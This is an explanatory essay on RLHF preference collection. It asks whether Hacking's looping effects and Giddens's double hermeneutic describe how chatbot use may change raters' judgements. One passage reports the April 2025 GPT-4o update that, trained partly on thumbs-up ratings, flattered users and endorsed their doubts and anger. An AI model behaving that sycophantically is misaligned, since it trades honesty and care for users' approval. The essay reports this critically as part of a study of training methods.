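# Looping effects and the double hermeneutic in measuring human preferences for AI training

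## How human preferences are collected to train AI

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model to write more answers like the ones picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI published its best-known version of the method in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, using judgements from people who had read very little chatbot prose. People making these judgements today have read a lot of it. If that reading has changed how they write, what they believe or what they like, their judgements partly reflect the influence of earlier models.

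Long before chatbots, scholars described how people and the concepts used to study them can change each other. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote of looping effects, in which people change in response to a classification, so the classification has to change too. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote of a double hermeneutic, in which social scientists' concepts and those of the people they study influence each other. Whether either idea fits AI training depends on what a developer collects when a person picks an answer.

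### What one choice measures

In June 2026 the technology outlet dev.ua, summarising a Business Insider report, described Marlin, a project at the data company Snorkel in which freelance software developers compare code from two AI models and choose the better one. Their choices help tune Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The freelancers do not know which model versions they are judging. In effect, their work teaches the assistant to write simpler, more maintainable code.

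A developer on such a project who has used chatbots since 2023 might compare two working solutions and pick the left one because it reads more cleanly. It may really be cleaner, and easier for the next programmer to change. She may be following the project's instructions. Or the left solution may name its variables and space its comments the way chatbots do, which looks like normal code to her after three years. The record of her choice would be the same in each case.

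People can at least test code by running it, but much of what chatbots write has no such test. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Developers turn to human preferences for questions like this, which have no right answer. These are also the questions where a rater's habits can most affect the outcome.

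Here, a *rater* is anyone who judges AI answers for training or evaluation, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. A *preference label* is the record of one judgement.

### A collection round, step by step

A *collection round* is one cycle of gathering labels, training on them and releasing the model. Developers publish little about their rounds. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, says that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of the public knowledge therefore still comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

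The round begins with written instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, wrote detailed guidance for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The guidance matters because the qualities wanted in an answer can conflict. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness while gathering training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in its final evaluations. A contractor could therefore correctly choose different answers under the two rules. Today, according to Lambert, the developer and a data vendor agree on long documents that set out priorities and corner cases before judging begins.

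Next, the developer needs questions and candidate answers. Most of the InstructGPT questions came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. For the first of those models, OpenAI had to ask its contractors to write questions, because people seldom sent instruction-like requests to GPT-3, the plain language model it started from. So the released model affected the data from the beginning by influencing what people thought to ask. The answers come from the developer's own models. Developers now tend to favour answers from the same family as the model being trained, because each family has its own writing patterns and labels are more useful on text from a closely related model. A side effect is that raters choose only among answers the latest models already produce, so they cannot pick a style those models have dropped.

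Raters then choose among the answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Raters now commonly see two answers at a time, often with a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales allow a tie, while others require raters to prefer one answer. Developers usually record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, so a strong preference and a faint one can get the same label. Even trained raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

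Collecting human preferences is an industrial process. In Lambert's example, a smallish contract costs around $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and much of the early material is thrown away. Anthropic still buys this kind of work. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces a clause from the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 that mentions platform workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

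The developer uses the labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer, including answers that no rater has seen. OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of the raters whose labels it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the language model moves too far from its starting point. Deciding how strongly to optimize for an imperfect score is a separate problem. The developer then tests the language model and releases it.

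Ouyang and colleagues noted that the labelling and training steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected from the current best model, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 2, which Lambert cites, went through 14 stages of data collection. From about the second round, the raters could be people who already use the first round's model.

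### Where ordinary users' feedback enters

Users supply labels as well as questions. Chatbot developers sometimes show users two answers and ask which is better, and most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some developers use these signals only to compare models, while others train on them.

OpenAI has used feedback from users both to test models and to train them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries out a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their usage patterns. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it also added the thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes together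 caused this behaviour, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified it.

Meta has gone further towards making users the raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid annotators who follow guidelines supply "proxy preferences defined by researchers" and that the preferences of the people who use the product should count directly. They trained a reward model on heart-emoji reactions from the Meta AI chatbot to predict which answers would receive a heart. They combined it with two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' labels. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version that gave hearts the most weight drew 28% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight.

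About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, and these hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and what the paper calls AI bonding. Users often leave one as a friendly way to end a conversation.

Hired raters and users who react to a chatbot can differ in their *AI exposure*, which matters for what their labels measure and has little to do with expertise. AI exposure means any contact with AI output that could alter a rater's label, before or during the task. A developer could, with some trouble, hire people who have hardly used a chatbot, but a user who reacts to a chatbot's reply, for example with a heart, has had some exposure by definition, quite possibly from several turns of the same conversation.

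### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, builds it up as follows. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the total, pA/(pA + pB). Now write each strength as p = exp(r). The score r can take any value, positive or negative, which suits a neural network. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

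P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2.

Fitting the reward model reverses this process, working from raters' choices to scores. For each label, the training procedure imposes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the 60–40 case, the average penalty is 0.693 if the model scores both answers equally and 0.927 if it scores A 2 points higher. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.673, when A scores 0.41 points higher, so training moves the difference in scores towards that value.

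The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so scores have no natural zero. The gap between the same two answers can therefore be compared from one round to the next, but the raw scores cannot. The formula also gives the same gap of 0.41 whether a hundred people each waver, choosing A 60% of the time, or 60 of them firmly want A and 40 firmly want B.

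Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived from the same formula in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that the language model can supply the score itself. The more likely the trained model is to write an answer, compared with the starting model, the higher that answer scores. Training uses the labels directly to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. DPO still relies on the same theory of preference as methods that train a separate reward model.

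### The assumption of independent preferences

In all these methods, the score depends only on the question and the answer, with no term for the rater, the date, or any chatbot the rater had used beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that a hidden reward function generates people's preferences and that the developer has a fixed set of comparisons sampled from it. Recent work uses the same language. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (May 2026) defines the score as the "latent true reward function representing human preferences", and in *FestDPO* (2026) a hidden reward "governs the preference outcomes".

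The assumption is that a label records a preference that exists independently of the measurement. It implies that the question did not help create the preference, although psychologists have evidence that it often does. It also implies that models from earlier rounds did not shape the preference.

Suppose raters are shown the same two answers again two years later. This time 65% choose A, and the fitted difference rises from 0.41 to 0.62. If the second claim is right and preferences are independent of the models, the rise came from chance, a different mix of raters or some outside change in taste. But if a model that writes like A has become widely used in the meantime, it may have caused the rise. The labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the new reward model will score A's style higher whichever is true.

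People in the field know that the assumption is doubtful. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the premises, often unstated, that RLHF took from economics and control theory. One is that the reward model remains a sound target even though people's preferences shift over time and between contexts. They also ask, without answering, whether labelling example after example changes the rater's own preferences. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says more directly that preferences "drift during and after labeling", which is a problem for anyone who trains on labels collected earlier.

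The practical defence is that a formula can be useful without being true. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". A developer who wants to predict which answers people will choose next month may not care how they came to like them. Han and colleagues offer some support for this view. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from their heart-predicting model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from live users. The model predicted well, but the correlation would be much the same whether users' tastes had stayed fixed or had slowly changed along with the product.

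The assumption may matter little for a single round. It matters more when a developer treats the labels as evidence of what people would want without the models, or uses new labels to evaluate the last model, because by then the raters may have spent months using it.

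## Hacking's looping effect

If a developer's earlier models have changed its raters, the developer is measuring something its own work has altered. Hacking found a similar difficulty in psychiatry, criminology and other sciences that sort people into types. He wrote about it for more than twenty years, in studies of subjects including suicide, child abuse, obesity and the poverty line.

Hacking claimed that a new scientific classification can create a new way to be a person. Ortiz Bautista (2017), in *Making Up People and Styles of Scientific Reasoning*, traces this broader idea to Hacking's 1983 conference paper "Making Up People", published in 1986. In "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), Hacking described how the effect feeds back to the scientists. In the central passage, which Tsou (2025) quotes in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, experts sort people and form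 theories about them, and the people come to see themselves and behave differently. The experts then have to revise their categories and theories, and the revised versions change people again, "loop upon loop".

Sociologists had already studied how a label such as "criminal" changes the person given it. Hacking added that the label may then have to change too (Laimann, 2018, *Capricious Kinds*).

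### Multiple personality in five parts

In *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking (2006) used multiple personality to show how a loop works. Psychiatrists gave this diagnosis to people who seemed to have several personalities. Around 1970, a few sensational cases that resembled ones from a century earlier came to light, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. The early patients had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was 17.

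Hacking divides the story into five elements: a classification, the people classified, institutions, knowledge and experts.

The classification is the diagnosis itself, which at first described someone with two or three personalities. As patients came in with more, psychiatrists added the larger number to the standard description, so later patients were diagnosed under a different description from the first. Tsou (2007) writes in *Hacking on the Looping Effects of Psychiatric Classifications* that by the mid-1980s psychiatrists also regarded repeated child abuse as an essential feature of the disorder.

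At first the patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, and then they had stranger ones. The new vocabulary also gave them new things to do. *Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2009) quotes a passage from Hacking's 1995 book on the subject, in which a patient who would once have had a mood swing could now be "switching to a persecutor alter". Some patients built a social life around the diagnosis. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be bars for "splits" like there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to a bar for splits. The psychiatrists now had more extreme cases to describe.

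The institutions included clinics, the annual meetings of a professional society and weekend courses for therapists, some of which Hacking attended. Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera devoted television shows to the subject. All this gave the therapists professional standing and spread the diagnosis from a few consulting rooms to a large public, including people who might recognise themselves in it.

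Hacking uses "knowledge" to mean what people in these institutions teach and treat as basic fact, whether or not it is true. Experts taught that early sexual abuse caused the disorder and that 5% of the population had it. Much of the public came to believe the abuse theory too, partly because of television. Patients who knew the supposed cause then recovered memories of abuse, and a therapist could take each memory as more support for the theory.

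The experts produce this knowledge, judge whether it is sound and use it to treat patients. Their therapy came to include drawing out more alters, which helped raise the number they then recorded as a symptom. Other experts resisted. Hacking tells of a patient in Ontario who announced to her doctor that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked for her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and said that this was the person he was treating. Hacking thought that if the doctor convinced her, she would probably become a very different kind of person than if she had been treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

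Hacking calls his five-element framework banal, but he introduced it because his earlier writing could give the impression that a name changes people by itself. The framework makes it easier to see that a name affects people through those who teach it, pay for it, treat patients according to it or argue against it.

This evidence is historical, not experimental, since nobody assigned patients at random to believers and sceptics. The two camps could also read the same rise in cases differently. Believers could say that the patients had always existed and doctors had missed them, while sceptics could say that there had never been any real cases. In a shorter version of the lecture for the London Review of Books, Hacking tried to avoid this dispute by separating two claims. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that in 1955 this was not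 a way to be a person. Nobody then experienced themselves or dealt with family, friends and employers in this way, but by 1985 people did. Hacking believed both claims but thought that the two camps could at least agree on the second, and he held that the looping effect works through what it describes.

Autism shows why Hacking kept the claims apart. He thought it absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950. But nobody could live as one then, because doctors first had to diagnose autism in children and then notice that some of them grew up to manage well. Other adults who had never been diagnosed could then recognize themselves in the description, so a loop can form around a real condition.

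### Interactive kinds and moving targets

Philosophers use *kind* for a group of things that share properties, such as quarks or horses. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking divided kinds into interactive and indifferent ones. Calling something a quark makes no difference to it, so "quark" is an indifferent kind. An interactive kind, such as "child abuse" or "depression", can change the people it classifies once they, or others around them, know of it and institutions use it.

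From this Hacking concluded that the targets of the natural sciences "are stationary", while those of the social sciences "are on the move". A researcher's accurate statement about a group of people can later become inaccurate, partly because the researcher's colleagues acted on it.

In Hacking's account of schizophrenia, which Laimann summarises, the target moves twice. When psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis, they stressed flat emotion and thought that hearing voices was a minor symptom found in other conditions too, so patients reported voices freely. About thirty years later, psychiatrists drawing up formal criteria found voices in all their schizophrenic patients and made them a major sign of the illness. Schizophrenia then became a diagnosis to avoid. Patients stopped mentioning voices, and psychiatrists gave them less weight again. A sound survey of symptoms from either period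 might have misled a doctor in the other.

Counting people gets harder too. The first large, well-designed count of autistic children, in the London district of Camberwell, found 4.5 in every 10,000. Hacking's essay mentions a 2006 report of 57 in every 10,000 among American children. The rise alone can't show whether autism had become more common or doctors had widened the definition and grown more alert to it, and researchers were still arguing over the explanation.

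Hacking still thought that scientists make discoveries, even when they study moving targets. He allowed that a rare set of genetic anomalies might turn out to cause most autism, which would be a fixed target. "But it, the anomaly, is not autism," he said. The disability as people live with it and doctors describe it had changed a good deal in sixty years.

In the 2006 lecture, Hacking said that he "utterly" rejected the idea of interactive kinds as a distinct class, and he rejected the idea of natural kinds too. His critics, though, have mostly objected to the sharp division he drew in 1999. "Interactive kind" is still a useful label for any category whose members can change because the category exists and people act on it.

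### Wolves, microbes and awareness

Khalidi accepts that looping effects exist but argues that they aren't limited to human beings. His main example is the dog. About 15,000 years ago, people began to classify certain wolves as tamer than others and, knowingly or not, to breed from the tamest. The offspring were tamer still, and eventually the animals were so unlike wolves that people revised their classification, adding a new category for them and later categories for breeds such as the golden retriever.

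Tsou's 2025 paper adds a case from botany. After governments classed marijuana as an illegal drug, growers moved it into hidden plantations and produced strains with far more THC, its main psychoactive compound. The plants changed so much that botanists had to revise how they classify cannabis and now disagree over whether it is one species or several.

Hacking had several answers to examples like these. In "Making Up People" he wrote that doctors classify tuberculosis bacteria as harmful and vaccinate against them, but "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that words alone seldom change a psychiatric patient either, because someone has to pass the diagnosis on and treat the patient accordingly. The reply is strong, since Hacking's own five-part framework makes much the same point.

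Hacking also objected that feedback in animals works over many generations and not on individuals. But people train dogs as well as breed them, so a single dog can change in its lifetime. Khalidi also sees no reason why a slow loop should matter less to philosophy than a fast one.

The remaining difference is awareness. Hacking wrote that microbes adapt to drugs, but not because they know what people are doing to them. Khalidi answers that if a looping effect requires awareness by definition, it is trivial to say that only humans have one. The requirement would also exclude some of Hacking's own cases. Hacking wrote that women refugees who speak no English may still, as a group, acquire the characteristics of women refugees because officials classify them that way. He allowed that a loop involving an infant could run through the family. He also said that interaction in the case of autism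 includes the effects on "other people with whom they are intimately connected". If such indirect effects count, it is hard to see why breeding and cultivation should not.

Khalidi seems to be right about the basic structure of the loop, which can evidently involve people who have never heard of the category, as long as others act on it. But awareness makes a practical difference, because people who know how others classify them can respond within months, whereas breeding takes generations. They can also fight the classification, which wolves could not do. Doctors medicalised homosexuality in the late nineteenth century, and the gay pride movement later took control of the category away from them.

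### Conditions that stay put

Tsou disputes a different step in the loop. In his reconstruction, Hacking argues that because people notice and react to how others classify them, a classification changes them and experts have to revise it, so the target is always moving. Tsou accepts that classification changes people but denies that experts must then revise the classification. A diagnosis of depression will affect almost anyone who receives it, but it forces a revision only if many patients change in the same way, and by enough that the old criteria no longer fit. Multiple personality met that condition, but Tsou argues that many other categories do not.

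His clearest example is HIV. A positive test can bring stress and stigma and change how a person lives, but it does not alter the virus or the symptoms by which doctors recognise the infection. The point is correct, but the case is an easy one because doctors define the condition by a virus, and no patient's reaction could make that definition out of date.

Schizophrenia is a harder test. Tsou's 2007 paper cites evidence that excess dopamine activity in one brain pathway accompanies hallucinations and delusions. Drugs that reduce this activity relieve the symptoms, and large enough doses of stimulants that increase it can bring them on. Tsou concludes that at least some forms of schizophrenia have a stable biological basis that labels will not change. Hacking's history of the diagnosis is compatible with this conclusion. The dopamine pathway could have worked the same way throughout, even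 as patients became more and then less willing to talk about voices and the list of symptoms used in clinics changed. That history is harder to reconcile with Tsou's later paper, which names schizophrenia as a classification without looping effects. If patients' changing reports led psychiatrists to give a symptom more and then less weight, the classification did loop. The history itself may be wrong, and Laimann relies on it only conditionally.

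Tsou uses comparisons between cultures to examine depression. The largest such study, published in 1983, found a common core of symptoms everywhere, including sadness, joylessness, anxiety and lack of energy. Other symptoms vary, with patients in China more often reporting headaches and dizziness, and Western patients more often reporting guilt. Tsou suggests that looping can create local subtypes like these while the core stays the same, and that the more uniform a condition is across cultures, the more biology determines it. However, uniformity is weaker evidence of biological causes when doctors in every country use the same textbook description, which could produce some of the agreement.

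Ortiz Bautista, who defends Hacking against critics including Khalidi and Tsou, thinks they have misread his project. On her reading, Hacking was asking how the scientific classification of people works, which is a separate question from whether a mental illness has a foundation in nature. Tsou's distinction is still worth keeping. Someone who claims to have found a looping effect has to show more than that people reacted to a label. And if a category is tied to something that people's reactions cannot change, such as a virus, part of the category will stay the same.

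### When people grow into the category

Tsou requires the category to change for there to be a looping effect. But people can also change to fit the category better, and then nobody sees any need to revise it. Laimann calls this stabilising feedback. She calls feedback destabilising when it changes people so that they no longer fit the category, as in the history of schizophrenia.

A man convicted of theft may resolve to obey the law from then on. But the conviction bars him from many jobs, which makes illegal income more tempting, and if he steals again, the label of thief will seem accurate. Laimann notes that such pressures can oppose each other, so it's difficult to predict which will have the stronger effect.

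Laimann's main example is the long argument over differences between men and women, which John Stuart Mill raised in *The Subjection of Women*. A society that expects the sexes to differ in character and ability brings up boys and girls differently and offers them different work. They develop habits and skills that suit their upbringing and work. Scientists then observe the differences and report them as natural, and their authority strengthens the expectations for the next generation. Laimann says bias in an overwhelmingly male research community also played a part. For a long time, researchers looked for the causes in brains and hormones and paid little attention to upbringing.

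Some philosophers don't see looping effects as a problem. Dominic Murphy has argued that if the social pressures last, the behaviour they produce can become stable enough to support predictions. Ron Mallon thinks stabilising feedback is more common and more powerful than destabilising feedback, so human categories may often change slowly enough for researchers to keep their theories up to date.

Laimann argues that researchers should look at whether they know the causes that keep a group the same or change it, rather than at how fast it changes or how stable it is. In thirty hours, a single bacterium of some strains can give rise to a population in which every letter of the genetic code has mutated thirty times. Biologists still understand bacteria well, partly because they know the mechanisms behind the change and can study them in the laboratory. Without such knowledge, predictions based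 on a category work only while the hidden causes stay in place. For example, someone who believed that women's low numbers in a profession were natural could have predicted those numbers accurately for decades, but would have been badly wrong once the profession opened to women.

Laimann traces the difficulty to a double meaning in many human categories. "Unemployed" describes a person without paid work who is available for it, but it also describes a stigmatized social position. Research on why unemployed people have worse health has mostly looked at the lack of money, structure and social contact that comes with having no job. A 2015 study by O'Donnell and colleagues, which Laimann cites, found evidence that the stigma also harms health and noted that little earlier work had examined the question. Researchers who study only the official definition can miss the effects of the label itself.

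Laimann allows that researchers may understand some human categories, including their feedback effects, well enough to use them with confidence. But she warns that a category can look well confirmed because people have come to fit it. Researchers can see that something is wrong when people stop fitting a category, but if people change to fit it, each new observation agrees with it, and the agreement is real. This happened for a time with multiple personality, when patients recovered the memories that their therapists' theory required.

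## Giddens's double hermeneutic and how both ideas apply to preference data

Patients with multiple personality had learned their doctors' theory of it. Giddens (1993) argued in *New Rules of Sociological Method*, first published in 1976, that people can take up the concepts of anyone who studies them, and that researchers have to start from the concepts people already use to make sense of their own lives. He called this two-way exchange the double hermeneutic, after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation.

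### People who already interpret themselves

A sociologist has to master the concepts of the people she studies as well as those of her own field, because what people are doing depends partly on what they think they are doing. A physicist needs only the concepts of physics, since particles have none of their own. Giddens takes an example from the philosopher Peter Winch. Economists use the term "liquidity preference" for people's wish to hold wealth as cash. They can sensibly apply it to a shopkeeper who has never heard of it, but only because he already knows what prices, costs and sales are.

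In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, an extract from *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) calls such terms second-order concepts because they presuppose the understanding of the people they describe. They become first-order concepts when people use them in their own lives, as the shopkeeper might if he read some economics and thought again about the cash in his till. Giddens believed this could happen with any finding about how society works, since the people involved can always learn of it and act on it.

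Giddens's 1993 edition discusses Hans Harbers and Gerard de Vries's study of a case from Dutch schools. Eleven researchers on the Project on Talents expected to find many children from poorer homes who were able enough for advanced secondary schools but did not attend them. Instead, they found that children went to schools that matched their abilities, and that the poorer children had already fallen behind in primary school. Most education authorities accepted this at first, and the government based its policy on it. Then another researcher reanalysed the same data with a different concept of talent and concluded that the unused talent did exist. That researcher's book helped to break up a public consensus about what meritocracy meant. Sociologists of education split into opposing camps, and their disagreements passed back into public debate.

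He already had the data and needed only a different idea of what counted as talent. Preference labels depend on concepts in the same way. OpenAI's changing priorities for its contractors are an example.

Harbers and de Vries noticed that when researchers and the public share the same assumptions, nobody sees them as assumptions, and the researchers look as independent as natural scientists. By the same reasoning, a developer whose raters all shared its idea of a good answer would get consistent labels and little hint that anyone could dispute that idea. Giddens accepted their Dutch study as a useful case but thought its framework too narrow. He thought common sense and social science need not change in step, and he expected many different connections between their changes.

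### How Giddens differs from Hacking

A diagnosis that patients learn about and live by fits both accounts. But Giddens is concerned with concepts that pass into general understanding, whoever takes them up. For example, shoppers who have learned to expect inflation may buy sooner, even though the term "inflation" doesn't sort them into types. Hacking is concerned with the people a category picks out. He traces what happens to them and how experts then have to revise the category. Giddens says only that popular use may compromise a term's technical meaning.

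They also differ over how much people need to understand. Hacking thought a classification could affect an infant through the family. In Giddens's account, someone has to grasp the concept, although not necessarily well enough to define it, because he held that much of what people know is practical. A rater could apply "helpful" consistently for months and still struggle to define it.

Giddens also expected the results to be erratic when people take up researchers' concepts, and he insisted that he was not describing "the existence of feed-back mechanisms". A thermostat has feedback, but it responds to a warm room the same way every time. People may apply a concept, misunderstand it or turn it against the researchers, and a false belief about themselves can change their conduct as much as a true one.

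This matters for predicting how raters will change. A developer can estimate the rate at which raters come to like chatbot prose more with every hour they read it, and allow for that change. But if raters learn an idea about chatbots and then decide what to do about it, their response last year may not reliably predict their response next year.

Critics of Giddens raised much the same objection that Khalidi raised against Hacking using the example of wolves. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina argued that natural objects also have causal powers and their own ways of receiving information, so the double hermeneutic is not unique to social science. William Lynch added that scientists change nature too, because many scientific laws hold only under conditions that someone has built in a laboratory. Giddens replied that scientists do not share knowledge with the objects they study in the way two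 people do, and that nobody thinks nature produces accounts of itself. He thus denied that the critics' examples involve understanding, but did not refute the causal influence they describe.

### A label classifies an answer, not a person

Both theories are about people, whereas a preference label records that answer A beat answer B. An answer can't become aware of its label or react to it, as a person could. This is the main objection to applying either theory to preference data, and it's a serious one.

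Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, make the same distinction. They describe a process in which people take up wording that AI systems produce, repeat it and build it into institutions such as style guides, which changes the language other people then meet. They gave this process its own name, recursive semantic normalization, because Hacking's looping effect concerns the classification of persons, while their process concerns newly generated wording.

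How much the objection excludes depends on what the word "interactive" describes. Drabek (2010), in *Interactive Classification and Practice in the Social Sciences*, points out that Hacking was inconsistent about this. Hacking said that the word applied to a way of classifying, not to the things classified, but his answer about microbes, that they don't know what people are doing to them, is about the things classified. If a looping effect requires the things classified to be aware of what people are doing to them, sorting answers cannot produce one; otherwise, the question is open.

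Preference training fits a wider account of looping effects, such as Khalidi's, well. Developers pick the answers that raters prefer and train a model to write more like them, much as breeders selected the tamest wolves. The next round's answers differ because of how people classified the last ones, and the standard for a good answer may have to change too. For example, once nearly every answer is polite, raters can no longer use politeness to tell better answers from worse ones and have to choose on some other basis.

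However, this loop could run even if the raters' own tastes never changed. Showing that AI has changed people's preferences therefore requires evidence about the people themselves, not just evidence that answers and standards have changed together.

### Where raters and users come in

Developers do classify people when they choose raters. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors for InstructGPT partly by how well their rankings of answers agreed with those of OpenAI's researchers. A candidate who knows about such a test has a reason to choose what she thinks the researchers would choose. If many candidates did this, the test would no longer identify people who shared the researchers' judgement, and the developer would need a new one. That would be a looping effect by Hacking's standard. If the developer kept the test, it would see agreement rise and might take this as a sign of better raters,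 which is the kind of false confirmation Laimann warned about.

Once hired, raters have to interpret what the developer means. Developers give special meanings to the ordinary words "helpful" and "harmless", much as social scientists did with "power" and "motive". A rater interprets the definition using her own sense of the word, and the developer then interprets her choice using the definition, so either can misunderstand the other.

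Ordinary users usually have no definition to go by, so the developer has to work out what they mean by their reactions. A heart on a Meta AI message, for instance, may only be a friendly goodbye. Giddens holds that an observer has to know what people mean by an act before redescribing it, and a developer that counts every heart as approval of the answer has skipped that step. He notes that an observer can reasonably call gold laid out for a god an investment of funds, and he would likewise allow Meta to describe a heart in terms its users would not choose.

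The developers' technical terms can also pass into ordinary use. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI published an explanation that called the problem sycophancy. A user who has learned the word may see flattery in an answer she would once have liked for its warmth, and press thumbs-down. This is an example of the double hermeneutic changing a preference label. It isn't a looping effect in Hacking's sense, because the word classifies the answer and not the user.

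"Sounds like AI" is closer to Hacking's cases because people apply it to writers as well as to text. Someone whose colleagues say his reports sound like AI may stop using the words that gave them that impression. "Delve" similarly became common in academic writing, then rarer once people associated it with chatbots. People then need other signs to recognise AI prose. The category can also affect labels directly if raters start to reject answers for a style that earlier raters rewarded.

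Users can also belong to categories they have never heard of. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe how Netflix places viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities" of taste. What a viewer watches changes her place among these categories and could in principle create a new one. They argue that people can respond knowingly only to classifications they know about. American lenders once refused loans to poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern and object. A borrower whose credit score depends partly on her phone's average battery level has no similar way to see how she is classified. A chatbot developer that adjusted its model to groups of users with similar tastes would be classifying those users in the same way, and few of them would be able to object.

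### People and systems that learn from each other

Sociologists have looked for this kind of mutual influence on social media, where companies have ranked and grouped users for years. Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, compare how people learn from one another with how machine-learning systems learn from data. Both kinds of learning build on a mass of earlier experience and need a steady supply of new material. Users supply the systems with posts, ratings and clicks, and what the systems then show them becomes part of the experience users learn from. Hired workers label and rate content throughout this process for little pay.

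In some of their examples, people change what they record because a system is judging them. Uber's Egyptian website told users that their own rating might fall if they never rated their drivers. A rating given for that reason reflects both the passenger's view of the driver and the passenger's wish to keep a good score.

Others concern taste. The dating app Tinder moved from a single desirability score towards matching people with similar tastes. On services that group people this way, users who behave inconsistently are harder to classify and so harder for others to find. Fourcade and Johns argue that this gives people a reason to "play to type". One heavy user of social media told them that you want to copy the behaviour and style of the people whose approval you value.

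These are illustrations in a theoretical essay, so they cannot show how common the behaviour is. Social media users also have more reason to perform than raters do, because other users can see their profiles and likes, whereas a thumbs-up to a chatbot is normally visible only to its developer. Conclusions about how people seek approval online may not apply to preference labels.

The way such systems revise their categories does carry over. In Hacking's history, psychiatrists had to notice that patients had changed and agree on a new description before they revised a category. Tsou questioned this revision step in Hacking's loop, but it becomes routine with a reward model, because fitting the model to new labels requires no such agreement. If slightly more raters choose answers with headings, the scores for headings rise slightly, whether or not anyone at the company has noticed a change.

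How far the scores move depends partly on what else is in the training data. Fourcade and Johns observe that the more data a system has already learned from, the less any new item counts. If a developer kept all its old labels and added a few new ones, its model would therefore go on reflecting older tastes for some time after its raters changed.

### Three ways a label can change

Suppose a rater now prefers answers laid out in bullet points but did not two years ago. She may be reacting to a category she knows about. For instance, she may have learned that the company gives more work to "reliable" raters, meaning those who agree with the majority, and guessed that the majority likes bullet points. Or she may have absorbed the pattern without noticing, because after thousands of chatbot answers a page of bullet points looks normal. Or she may have formed the preference only because she was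 asked. If the company has started showing her two answers side by side and requiring her to choose, she may pick the one that is easier to scan.

Hacking was mainly concerned with how people react to a category they know about. On his account, such a reaction is a looping effect when the category picks out people, as "reliable rater" does, and the developer eventually has to revise it. The reaction can push labels in either direction. Drabek imagines an American who reads that Americans are individualists, dislikes the description and tries to cultivate more communal values. If enough people did the same, political scientists would have to describe Americans differently. Similarly, a rater who learns that chatbots overuse bullet points might start to mark down responses that use them.

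It is harder to say whether absorption is a looping effect. Drabek argues that classifications also work through people who follow the resulting norms without reflection, and that Hacking overlooked this. Hacking did allow that some people are unaware of how others classify them, but they were still the people classified. Raters who absorb a model's style are not members of the category "good answer", so their case counts as a looping effect only on a wider account such as Khalidi's. Even then, somebody has to act on a classification. Preference training meets this condition because the developer scores answers as better or worse and trains the model accordingly. Raters who have never seen a score can then complete the loop if they grow used to the resulting style, choose it more often and so change the next scores.

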